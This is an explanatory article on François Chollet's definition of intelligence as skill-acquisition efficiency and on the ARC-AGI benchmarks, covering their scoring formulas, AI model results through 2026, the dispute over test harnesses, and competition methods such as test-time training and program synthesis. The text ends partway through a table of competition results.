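# François Chollet's influence on how the AI field defines and measures intelligence

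## Chollet's definition of intelligence and the ARC tests

François Chollet is a software engineer and AI researcher who created Keras, a popular programming library for building neural networks. He also co-founded Ndea, a research lab, and the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that runs tests and competitions for AI systems.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), written while he worked at Google, Chollet defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how much new skill a system gains for the knowledge and experience it uses. He also introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of visual puzzles based on that definition. People can adopt either the definition or the puzzles without the other. For example, a company can publish its model's ARC score while holding a quite different view of intelligence.

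### Why skill is not enough

Chollet objected to how AI researchers measured progress. They chose a task that takes intelligence in people, such as chess, Go or a video game, built a system that beat the best players, and counted the win as a step towards general intelligence. He thinks skill at such a task is evidence of general intelligence in people but not in machines. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, using an ability that would also help them learn many other things. A chess program can reach the same level without any ability that carries over to other tasks. When IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, researchers had learned how to build a chess program but little about human thought.

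Developers can, in Chollet's word, "buy" skill with prior knowledge, by working out the solution themselves and writing it into the program, or with training data. His example is a lookup table that pairs situations with good actions and responds to a new situation with the action for the nearest stored one. Given unlimited data, such a table could master any video game, but it would cope only with situations close to those it had stored. He also pointed to OpenAI Five, which beat top human players at Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of practice. Within days of its public release, players who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably.

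The Dota case supports the fairly narrow claim that high skill under training conditions can hide weakness under new ones. It does not prove that more data never brings broader ability, and Chollet left open the possibility that methods derived from deep learning might one day generalize more strongly. He wanted researchers to demonstrate this by measuring generalization directly, since a high score at a known game could not show it.

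### Older definitions of intelligence

The best-known formal rival came from two computer scientists. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, boiled down dozens of definitions to one: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then wrote it as a sum:

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment in E, the set of all computable environments, and V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so simple environments count most. Deep Blue scores very low on this measure because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many, and Deep Blue fails in nearly all the others.

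Legg and Hutter's measure adds up what an agent achieves without accounting for the knowledge its builders gave it, whereas Chollet's divides by that knowledge and by the experience the system used. Chollet also rejects their single absolute scale. He argues that human intelligence is itself specialized. People easily find near-shortest routes through a handful of points, but they do worse than a very simple rule of thumb at finding the longest route. He concludes that a measure of intelligence has to specify the range of tasks it covers, and that for now researchers can sensibly assess only the human range.

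Legg and Hutter's view of the importance of learning is closer to Chollet's than the formulas suggest. They wrote that intelligence seems to be the ability to adapt and learn as quickly as a problem allows, and they quoted a much older definition by the psychologist H. Woodrow, "the capacity to acquire capacity". Chollet did not originate the view of intelligence as learning ability, but he added to it by accounting for priors and experience. A researcher who stresses only fast learning may therefore not be drawing on his work.

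Psychologists had made a related distinction decades earlier between fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar kinds of problems, and crystallized intelligence, the ability to apply knowledge and skills already learned. Raymond Cattell, who published the distinction in the 1940s, usually gets the credit for it. Brown (2016), in *Hebb and Cattell*, concludes from the two men's correspondence that Cattell adopted and renamed two types of intelligence, A and B, that Donald Hebb had proposed. Chollet uses Cattell's terms for his own contrast, saying that most AI tests at the time measured crystallized skill and that he designed ARC to measure fluid intelligence.

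### The formula, symbol by symbol

Chollet distinguishes the system that learns, which he calls the "intelligent system", from the "skill program" it produces. For example, when a procedure trains a network to play a game, the procedure is the intelligent system and the trained network is the skill program. He attributes skill to the program and intelligence to the process that produced it. The system generates the skill program for a task during a training phase, and the program is then tested on new situations without the system's involvement.

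Chollet measures knowledge using algorithmic complexity, the same quantity that Legg and Hutter call K. He writes H(s) for the length of the shortest program that outputs s, and H(s|r) for the length of the shortest program that takes r as input and outputs s. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, whereas almost all long random strings require long programs and so have high complexity.

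With some superscripts left out, the definition reads:

$$I_{IS,\,scope}=\underset{T\in scope}{\mathrm{Avg}}\left[\omega_T\,\theta_T\sum_{C}P_C\,\frac{GD_{IS,T,C}}{P_{IS,T}+E_{IS,T,C}}\right]$$

- **IS** is the system under test, **scope** is the set of tasks that count, and **Avg** is the average over those tasks.
- **T** is one task. **θ** is the level of skill that counts as solving it, and **ω** is the value that whoever does the measuring places on solving it.
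- **C** is a curriculum, one possible course of training on the task. The sum covers only the curricula that bring the system up to skill θ, and **P with the subscript C** is the probability of each. A system that learns the task only some of the time therefore scores less.
- **GD** is generalization difficulty, H(Sol | TrainSol, IS₀) / H(Sol). Sol is the shortest program that solves the test situations, TrainSol the shortest one that does as well as possible on the training situations, and IS₀ the system before training. GD is the share of the solution that neither the training examples nor the system's initial contents supply. (Chollet's prose describes the share "explained" by them; his formula gives the unexplained remainder.)
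- **P with the subscripts IS and T** stands for priors, (H(Sol) − H(Sol | IS₀)) / H(Sol): the share of the solution that the system holds before it starts.
- **E** is experience. At each training step it counts the information that is both relevant to the solution and new to the system, then adds up the steps and divides by H(Sol). If a fast learner masters a task in ten steps and a slow one needs a hundred, the fast learner pays nothing for the remaining ninety.

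To see how the parts work together, suppose systems A and B learn the same task to the same skill level. The shortest solution is 1,000 bits long. For each system, the training examples and initial contents don't supply 600 of those bits, so generalization difficulty is 0.6. Assume that ωθ equals 1 and that each system follows one curriculum with certainty. The engineers of a third system, C, built the complete solution into it.

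| System | Priors | Experience | Generalization difficulty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75 |
| C | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 / 1.0 = 0 |

A test of skill would rank all three equally. By Chollet's measure, A is twice as intelligent as B at this task, and C shows no intelligence, however well it performs. Skill that comes from extensive training data can also show no intelligence. If the training examples already cover everything in the test, the training solution passes the test unchanged and generalization difficulty drops to zero.

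Generalization difficulty conflicts with the common intuition, built into Legg and Hutter's measure, that the simplest explanation of past data best predicts the future. In Chollet's counterexample, a learner sees the point −0.75 labeled "false" and the point 0.15 labeled "true". The shortest rule that fits is "true if above zero", but this rule mislabels the next point, −0.1, which is true. A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. Chollet chose this example to show that the shortest rule can fail, and it doesn't show how often that happens.

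Nobody can calculate this score for a person or a real AI model, because it depends on algorithmic complexity, which no program can compute in general. Legg and Hutter named the same limit as the main drawback of their own measure. Chollet hoped for workable approximations. He also denied that his was the "one true" definition or that he meant it to win broad consensus. He would consider his message a success if it drew part of the field away from trying to beat humans at tests of skill and towards developing broad, human-like abilities, which researchers could do without using his formula.

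### How an ARC puzzle works

ARC is a proxy for the definition. Its score is the share of puzzles solved and includes none of the three quantities in the fraction. Chollet tried to control those quantities through the test's design: every solver gets the same few examples of each puzzle, the puzzles assume only a few kinds of prior knowledge, and neither the solver nor its developer should have seen the test puzzles before.

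One puzzle in the 2019 paper has three demonstration pairs, close to the average of 3.3. Each pair consists of an input grid and an output grid of coloured cells. The solver is not told the rule, but can infer from the pairs that the output completes a symmetrical pattern left unfinished in the input. The solver then receives a new input grid and has to build the whole output, including its height and width. Grids range from 1×1 to 30×30 cells and use up to ten colours. A grid of median height (9) and width (10) has 90 cells, and a single wrong colour fails the puzzle. Chollet originally allowed three attempts at each test grid, but ARC Prize now allows two.

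The knowledge that a solver needs falls under four heads:

- Objects: touching cells, or cells of one colour, form a thing. It persists when noise or another object hides part of it, and it can affect other objects by contact, as when a shape slides until it meets another.
- Goals: an input and an output can look like the start and end of a purposeful act, such as a line that turns at obstacles to reach a target.
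- Numbers: counting, comparing, sorting, and adding or subtracting quantities up to about ten.
- Geometry and topology: lines, rectangles, symmetry, rotation, scaling, connection, inside and outside.

The list follows Core Knowledge theory, which ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* credits to the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke. According to the theory, people are born with these basic expectations or acquire them very early. Psychologists still treat it as a hypothesis. For example, *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain* presents core knowledge as the strongest version of one explanation for what surprises infants. Chollet conceded that ARC might not capture innate knowledge correctly.

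Chollet wrote that AI systems with more extensive priors than those he listed for the test should not take it. But people now use it to test large language models, which learn from vast amounts of human writing before they see a single puzzle. Their scores fit his 2019 definition only if that extra knowledge does not help, so it is important to keep the puzzles new.

### ARC-AGI-2: harder to search

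The foundation later renamed the original puzzles ARC-AGI-1. Their main flaw, exposed in the first public competition in 2020, was that brute-force search could solve many of them. Programs of this kind try enormous numbers of combinations of ready-made grid operations until one reproduces the demonstrations. The best entry solved only 20% of the private puzzles, but Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) report in *ARC-AGI-2* that all the entries together solved 49%, mostly by this method. Nearly half the test could therefore reward computing power instead of the efficient reasoning Chollet wanted to reward. Organizers also reused the same 100 private puzzles in every competition from 2020 to 2024, and some 10,000 published scores gave entrants small hints about them.

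ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids and the assumed knowledge but made the rules more complex. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the tests, puts most ARC-AGI-1 puzzles at one or two reasoning steps. In the newer puzzles, several rules often apply at once, or each step depends on the result of the one before. In one puzzle, the solver stacks shapes at the left or right side depending on a cue such as the colour of their outline. In another, small coloured rectangles with holes show how to colour the other shapes, so a shape with two holes takes the colour of the rectangle with two holes. Extra steps make blind search much harder because the number of possible programs grows exponentially. With 100 operations to choose from, for example, there are 100 one-step programs and ten billion five-step ones.

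### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

In its technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation says it believes that, despite the harder grids, leading models had less need to adapt to new puzzles because they had trained, by accident or design, on so many ARC-like ones. Static puzzles also leave out part of what the foundation wants to measure, because the solver receives all the evidence at the start and knows what kind of answer to give.

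ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with 135 small turn-based games, which *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) calls the first major change of format since 2019. The player sees a 64×64 grid in up to 16 colours and can use at most five keys, an undo, and a click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to explore, build a model of how the game works, infer the goal, and then plan and carry out a way to reach it. Each game has at least six levels, and later ones combine ideas from earlier ones.

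Chollet had sketched something similar in 2019. He listed ARC's all-or-nothing scoring as one of its weaknesses, and suggested letting solvers interact with a puzzle and scoring them by how much feedback they needed. He called that a more direct measure of intelligence as he had defined it.

The ARC-AGI-3 score puts the idea into practice by counting actions. The formula in the technical report is

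$$S=\min\left(1,\;\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

where *a* is the number of actions the AI agent took to finish a level and *h* is the human baseline, at launch the second-lowest count among people meeting the game for the first time. If the baseline is 10 actions and the agent takes 20, it scores (10/20)² = 0.25, or 25%. Without the square it would get 50%, which the designers thought too generous for such an inefficient run. An unfinished level scores zero.

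After launch the foundation changed both the baseline and the cap, for reasons it gives in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. In at least one level an unlucky early choice could put the lowest count out of reach, so a baseline set by one of the fastest players partly measured luck. And a player who beat the baseline everywhere except on one level still ended below 100%. The baseline is now the upper median: if four people finish a level, the third-lowest count. The formula in the official scorer, as *VISTA* (2026) prints it, is

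$$S=\min\left(1.15,\;\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

An agent that needs 8 actions against a baseline of 10 would score (10/8)² ≈ 156%, which the cap reduces to 115%. An agent that needs 20 actions would still score 25%.

A game's score is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number, so the sixth level counts six times as much as the first, which is an easy tutorial. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* also caps the score for a game with unfinished levels, so an agent that completes five of six levels can score at most 15/21, or about 71%. The final score is the average across all games.

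Action efficiency brings the test closer to the 2019 formula because it quantifies experience, though only part of it. It does not count reasoning steps or tool calls inside the model, or anything the model learned before the game began. An agent that had practised on thousands of similar games would need fewer moves and would look like a faster learner. To guard against this, the foundation keeps 110 of the 135 games unpublished and designed them to differ from the 25 that developers can see.

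## What AI companies report: ARC-AGI scores from 2024 to 2026

General-purpose language models made slow progress on ARC for years. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, according to Chollet, as quoted by Willison (2024). In December 2024 OpenAI presented o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers. It scored 75.7%.

### OpenAI's o3

ARC Prize tested o3 on 100 semi-private puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, which were unpublished but are sent to commercial models through their makers' interfaces. The first run stayed within the foundation's limit of $10,000, or at most $100 a puzzle. A second run used 172 times as much computing power and scored 87.5%, with roughly half as many wrong answers as the first. In his statement, Chollet gave no price for the second run.

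Chollet called the result a "surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities" and said that o3 adapted to new tasks in a way no earlier GPT model had. He also disclosed that OpenAI had trained o3 on ARC's public training puzzles. The puzzles are meant for training, but the score is not adjusted for the experience o3 gained from them.

*OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that the foundation announced the scores with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, at an OpenAI launch event. The foundation kept its main prize open because the rules required an open-source solution that reached 85% efficiently. The second run passed 85%, but it used a proprietary model and a very large amount of computing power.

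In April 2025 ARC Prize tested the public versions of OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o4-mini. At the highest reasoning setting, o4-mini answered only 29 of the 100 ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and got 89% of those right. ARC Prize warned readers not to treat this as a score, because it expected the model to do worse on the harder puzzles it had not answered. According to the notes to its *Leaderboard*, ARC Prize now counts a missing answer as wrong, which would lower the 89% to about 26%.

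### ARC results on model cards

In December 2025 ARC Prize (2025) reported that OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all put ARC-AGI results during the previous year on model cards, the documents in which developers describe a model and report its test results. The foundation has an interest in its test's popularity, but its account of why companies wanted the scores is plausible. In November 2025 it wrote that organisations were eager to announce ARC scores at product launches and even when start-ups were raising money. It started a program that month to certify results, because self-reported figures often used different puzzles or prompts and were hard to compare.

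Five AI labs also became donors that month, helping to fund the development of ARC-AGI-3, a test of their own products. ARC Prize says that donors get no access to hidden puzzles and cannot delay or change a result, and that staff with a stake in a lab take no part in decisions about that lab. Three outside academics review the testing method but not individual scores.

OpenAI wrote in *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch post for its September 2026 model, that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". It listed this score beside results on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and ExploitBench, a test of hacking skill. OpenAI presented ARC there as one more difficult test that the model had mastered, without the special status that Chollet gives it. A developer could report the score simply because customers and rivals look at it.

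The foundation's own tables are weaker evidence of uptake, because the foundation decides which models to test. In late November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed 38 releases since June from 14 developers, including Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. Only 19 had an ARC-AGI-3 score. Some prominent models went months without one. When Astra came out, Willison noted that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 still had no published result.

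### How far the scores moved

The table lists some of the leading scores on each version. ARC-AGI-3 needs a harness, the software around a model that controls its tools and memory. The standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, while a provider adapter uses the developer's own memory features. The o3 score on ARC-AGI-2 comes from Chollet and colleagues' paper on that test. The last three scores come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), which reported results that the foundation released on 4 December. The other scores are ARC Prize's figures. A dash marks a score published without a cost.

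| Test | Model | Date | Score | Harness | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | o3 | Dec 2024 | 75.7% | none | within $10,000 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | o3, high compute | Dec 2024 | 87.5% | none | 172 times the compute |
| ARC-AGI-2 | o3 | May 2025 | 3% | none | — |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Dec 2025 | 37.6% | none | $2.20 a puzzle |
| ARC-AGI-2 | GPT-5.6 | Jul 2026 | 92.5% | none | — |
| ARC-AGI-2 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Nov 2026 | 95.8% | none | — |
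| ARC-AGI-3 | leading models | Mar 2026 | under 1% | standard | — |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Jul 2026 | 7.8% | standard | — |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra | Sep 2026 | 62.7% | standard | $26,098 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra | Sep 2026 | 99.9% | adapter | $18,817 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Nov 2026 | 70.3% | standard | — |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Nov 2026 | 100% | adapter | — |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Nov 2026 | 81.2% | standard | — |

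ARC-AGI-1 no longer distinguishes between the strongest models, since ten releases on the foundation's results page share a score of 98.5%. On ARC-AGI-2, the best models' scores rose from almost zero to near the maximum in eighteen months.

Models that did well on the ARC-AGI-2 grid puzzles at first did poorly on the ARC-AGI-3 games. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in the same month. Inkling 2 Small, which Thinking Machines released in November, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Some gap was likely because the games also test exploration and goal-finding, but OpenAI argued that the test software caused much of GPT-5.6's gap.

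### The harness dispute

A model has nothing to remember in a grid puzzle, but an ARC-AGI-3 game can run to hundreds of moves. The harness determines what the model can still see of its earlier moves when it chooses the next one.

At launch, ARC Prize gave every model the same system prompt and kept custom-built harnesses off its official leaderboard. According to the news site The Decoder, the foundation wanted to measure the model's general intelligence, not that of the people who had built a system for the task. In tests with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 with a hand-crafted harness scored 97.1% on a game that was already known and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The comparison covers only two games, but the drop is so large that the first score must have depended heavily on the harness.

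Scores under the official rules stayed close to zero for months. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. Around the time Opus 4.8 scored 1.5%, ARC Prize reworded its default prompt to invite models to carry notes forward, as it announced in *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. Scores from before and after that change are therefore not strictly comparable, even though both count as standard.

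GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% puzzled OpenAI, because the same model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders traced part of the trouble to two features of the official harness:

- It discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. Sol could see what it had done, along with brief notes, but not the thinking behind it. The technology site Noqta gives the example of a model that knows it moved a purple block but has lost the hypothesis that made the move worth trying.
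- Once the record of the game passed 175,000 characters, it dropped the oldest part. The model could then lose what it had discovered in its first moves.

OpenAI instead kept the private reasoning in the conversation and used compaction, which summarizes the earlier part of a conversation that has grown too long rather than deleting it. Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output. Bigio and Sanders estimated that the average human tester would score 48%.

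They argued that OpenAI trains and sells its models to keep their reasoning, so a test meant to reflect real use should let them keep it. The threefold gain supports the narrower point that the official harness held this model back. But OpenAI ran the comparison on its own product and gave no separate score for each setting. The 38.3% also comes from the public games and the official 7.8% from the semi-private ones, so the higher score is not a corrected version of the lower one.

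ARC Prize responded to the problem by measuring both ways. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, reports a best score of 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with what ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter. Both use the same games and scoring. The standard harness also keeps the interface the same for every company. Each model gets all the information it needs to solve the game, but has to decide what to write down in notes that the testers can read. The adapter lets the memory system vary, so Astra could keep its hidden reasoning between moves and use OpenAI's compaction.

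The foundation defends the standard harness as the way to compare companies on equal terms. It defines AGI as a system that can learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human, and believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with that minimal interface. It says the adapter instead measures how well a model performs with the features its developer designed for it.

Memory affected Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning did. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% through the adapter, 34 points above its best standard result at maximum effort. On games it solved both ways, Astra used 49% fewer tokens (the units of text a model processes) with the adapter.

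ARC Prize's original objection to custom harnesses barely applies to this adapter. The Duke harness was hand-crafted for a particular game, whereas the adapter uses general features that any developer can call, as TNW pointed out in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. A stronger argument for a common interface is that companies build different memory systems and outsiders cannot read the hidden reasoning that Astra carries from move to move. The standard score is better for ranking models, though the adapter score better indicates what a customer could get from the product.

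Many reports nonetheless compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which overstates the improvement because the harness changed along with the model. TNW made this comparison in its launch coverage and later corrected it to 62.7% against 7.8%, still an eightfold rise in less than two months. TNW also noted that OpenAI's press draft gave the adapter score as 98.6%, while the live post gave 99.99%. The 98.6% figure matches ARC Prize's result at maximum effort. The adapter scores ranged from 96.7% to 99.9% across six effort settings, and ARC Prize runs each test only once, so differences of about a point mean little.

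Mixing harnesses can change which model appears to be ahead. Faisal reports that with the standard harness, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads at 81.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra scores 70.3%. ARC Prize's results page lists them in the opposite order, with GPT-6.2 at 100% and Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. The page has a single ARC-AGI-3 column with no harness labels, although the foundation promises in its policy to label every result. The column's 97.46% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon matches the adapter score Faisal gives, while its 7.78% for GPT-5.6 is a standard score.

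The adapter's effect varied by model, so readers cannot correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount. It added about 30 points for GPT-6.2 Astra, 37 for GPT-6 Astra and 48 for Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 49.8% with the standard harness.

### Cost and efficiency

ARC Prize calculates costs from companies' retail prices, and its leaderboard plots them against scores as "a key measure of efficiency". Companies have only partly adopted this practice. OpenAI reported the reduction in output when it argued for its own harness in July, but it did not include a cost in its sentence about Astra's 99.9%, and the dollar figures came from ARC Prize.

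In those figures, GPT-6 Astra often scored higher in runs that cost less. With the standard harness, it scored 38.6% for $48,090 at medium effort and 62.7% for $26,098 at maximum effort. More reasoning about each move probably leads to fewer wasted moves, and every move costs money. All twelve of Astra's published runs exceeded the $10,000 per-run limit in the foundation's policy.

Human testers cost much less than Astra. The foundation paid them about $12.78 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. If Astra's runs covered the same 55 semi-private games that the foundation used for Opus 4.8, they cost about $340 a game for the 99.9% score and $475 a game for the 62.7% score.

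Astra was a more efficient learner than the median successful human, measured by number of actions. Running through the adapter at maximum effort, it used fewer actions on 96% of levels and averaged 51.7% fewer per level. The foundation found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected models to remain less efficient than people even after they could finish the games.

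Chollet's formula does not include computing power or price, so Astra's low move count is more relevant to his definition than its cost is. A company that starts to publish cost per task is following the foundation's reporting practice. Someone who rejects the definition could also find that practice useful.

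## What competitions and experiments show about test-time adaptation and program synthesis

Developers usually train a neural network and then freeze its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Chollet thinks a frozen network mostly reapplies patterns from its training data, so it fails on new kinds of problems. He wants systems to adapt to each task while they work on it, which researchers call test-time adaptation. He also wants them to search for a program that solves the task, with a neural network suggesting where to look.

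In June 2024 Chollet told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that OpenAI had probably set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years. He blamed the company for ending open publication of leading research, and said that excitement about large language models had left other approaches with too little attention. That month he and the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop launched the ARC Prize, which offered $600,000 to the first team to solve 85% of the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Only teams that published their code could win. In *ARC Prize 2024*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) argued that AI systems had memorized ever more data since 2020 but had become hardly any more general.

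### Two methods on one puzzle

Most successful ARC entries since then have used test-time training, program synthesis or both. The toy puzzle below is much easier than a real one but shows how they work. B is a blue cell, R a red cell and a dot an empty one.

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration 1 | B · · | · · R |
| Demonstration 2 | B B · · | · · R R |
| Demonstration 3 | · B · · | · · R · |
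| Test | · · B B · | ? |

The rule is to reverse the row and turn blue cells red, so the answer is · R R · ·.

Test-time training updates a network's weights on the new puzzle's own demonstrations. Ekin Akyürek and colleagues published an influential version in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Abstract Reasoning* (2024). It works roughly like this:

1. **Build practice tasks.** The software hides the output of one demonstration and keeps the other two as examples. Three demonstrations give three practice tasks with known answers.
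2. **Augment them.** It rotates, reflects and recolours each practice task. In one variant, green cells might turn yellow instead of blue cells turning red. For ordinary two-dimensional grids, the eight possible rotations and reflections turn three practice tasks into 24, and colour changes produce many more.
3. **Update the weights.** The network trains briefly on the practice tasks. Usually only a small set of added weights changes, which keeps the cost down. The result is a temporary model for this one puzzle.
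4. **Predict and vote.** The temporary model answers several transformed copies of the test input. The software reverses each transformation and submits the two most common answers.

*ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar system that scores each candidate answer instead of taking a vote. The score combines the probabilities that the model gives to that answer across the transformed copies.

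Akyürek and colleagues removed parts of their method to see which ones mattered. On a sample of 80 puzzles, a small language model already trained on ARC-like tasks solved 5 without test-time training and 29 with it. It solved 13 when they left out the rotations and other transformations, and 22 when all the puzzles shared one set of added weights. Test-time training caused most of the gain, but much of its benefit came from transformations people had chosen to suit ARC. The team's competition entry scored 62.8% on the public puzzles and 47.5% on the semi-private ones, according to Chollet and colleagues.

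Program synthesis means searching for a program that reproduces the demonstrations and then running it on the test input. With a language model as the programmer, the steps are:

1. **Propose.** The model reads the demonstrations and writes many short programs. One might push the coloured block to the right-hand edge and paint it red.
2. **Run.** The computer tries each program on the demonstrations. The "push" program gets the first two right, but it returns · · · R for the third.
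3. **Repair.** The model sees the wrong output and revises the program, perhaps to one that reverses the row and paints blue cells red. The new program reproduces all three demonstrations.
4. **Select.** The computer runs the surviving programs on the test input. If they disagree, it submits the answers that most of them support.

Ryan Greenblatt used this approach in 2024 to score 43% on the semi-private puzzles, with GPT-4o writing thousands of Python programs for each one. Jeremy Berman added an evolutionary step, in which the model produces new versions of the most promising programs. In 2025 he switched from Python to instructions in plain English.

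SOAR, by Julien Pourcel, Cédric Colas and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, also trains the language model on its own search attempts. Even failed programs can be used for training, because each one correctly solves some other puzzle. The "push" program above would be right if the third output were · · · R, so SOAR can relabel the example with that output. According to ARC Prize, SOAR solved up to 52% of ARC-AGI-1 with open models and no hand-written solutions to learn from.

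Program synthesis lets a solver check a candidate program by running it on the demonstrations, a check that direct prediction lacks. But neither method dominates. Chollet and colleagues write that researchers found the two solved noticeably different puzzles, so many teams combined them. They also concede that program synthesis guided by deep learning did not decisively beat brute-force search in 2024. One brute-force entry reached 40% on the private puzzles, close to what Greenblatt had achieved with GPT-4o on the semi-private set. These results supported Chollet's argument for program search more than his argument that neural networks should guide it.

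### Which parts do the work?

Competition entries usually combine many techniques, so it is hard to tell from a high score how much each one contributed. One example is the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which the company Sapient Intelligence released in 2025. It has only 27 million parameters, or adjustable weights, and a brain-inspired design in which a slow module plans while a fast one handles details. Its score of about 41% on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles drew a lot of attention to that design.

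*The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, published by ARC Prize in August 2025, examined which parts of the model accounted for its score. Replacing its two modules with an ordinary transformer of similar size changed accuracy by no more than about five percentage points. HRM also feeds its answer back into itself and tries to improve it, a much less publicized feature that mattered more. Adding a single round of this raised accuracy by 13 points. The researchers also trained a version only on the demonstrations from the puzzles it would face in the test. It still scored 31%, so most of HRM's performance came from fitting those particular puzzles, much as in test-time training.

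Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau built on HRM with the Tiny Recursive Model, a single network with 7 million parameters. It keeps a draft answer and a separate set of working notes. In each of up to 16 rounds, it updates the notes several times and then revises the answer. *ARC Prize 2025* reports scores of 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. The simpler design outscored HRM, which is further evidence that HRM's performance came from repeated revision.

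CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, takes a more extreme approach, starting each puzzle with a random network of 76,000 parameters and training it on that puzzle alone. This takes about 20 minutes on one consumer graphics card. Training searches for the shortest description that accounts for the demonstrations and the test input, and CompressARC generates the missing output from that description. It solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles and 4% of ARC-AGI-2.

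The foundation groups these models as "zero-pretraining" methods, but they use very different amounts of experience. HRM and the Tiny Recursive Model train on a large collection of ARC puzzles and altered copies, while CompressARC trains on one puzzle at a time. CompressARC is therefore the best evidence that adaptation alone can solve some new problems. It still has priors in Chollet's sense, because its network is designed to treat rotated or recoloured versions of a puzzle alike.

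Other small models have done better with more ARC data. In *ARC Is a Vision Problem*, Hu, Cy and colleagues (2026) treated each puzzle as a picture to transform. They trained an image model from scratch on ARC puzzles, added test-time training and reached 60.4% on ARC-AGI-1. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde reports training a small transformer for an hour and a half on one graphics card, using the training puzzles and the evaluation puzzles' demonstrations, with the test answers hidden. These results show that moderate scores on the original puzzles don't require a large language model.

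ARC-AGI-2 was much harder for small models. Ivan Sorokin and Jean-François Puget of NVIDIA, competing as NVARC, won the 2025 contest with a score of 24.03%. They relied heavily on additional training data, fine-tuning a 4-billion-parameter model on large numbers of synthetic puzzles, and combined it with test-time training and parts of the Tiny Recursive Model. By Chollet's definition, the synthetic puzzles count as experience, so NVARC's higher score does not make it a more efficient learner than the Tiny Recursive Model. The result supports test-time training as a practical tool, but it also shows how much entrants could raise their scores by preparing for the format.

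Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* takes the opposite approach with AlexNot, a program searcher that has no neural network. AlexNot scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for about $0.000035 per puzzle, and a combination of AlexNot and NVARC scored 31.53% on the competition leaderboard. NVARC's 24.03% comes from the private puzzles, so the difference between that and 31.53% doesn't reliably measure what AlexNot added.

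Developers can also build a refinement loop around a finished commercial model, in which the model proposes a solution, checks it against feedback and revises it, without any change to its weights. The start-up Poetiq did this with Google's Gemini 3 Pro and raised its ARC-AGI-2 score from 31% to 54%, according to *ARC Prize 2025*. The cost rose from $0.81 to $31 a puzzle. The underlying model stayed the same, so the software around it must have caused the improvement. But some of the gain may have come from spending 38 times as much rather than from the refinement itself, since Poetiq's result doesn't show how well the model would have done with many independent attempts at the same price.

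### The competitions up to December 2026

The scores below are the best on the private sets, which entrants' programs had to solve with limited computing power and no internet access. A dash marks a number missing from the organizers' reports.

| Contest | Test | Best score | Teams | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | ARC-AGI-1 | 20% | — | — |
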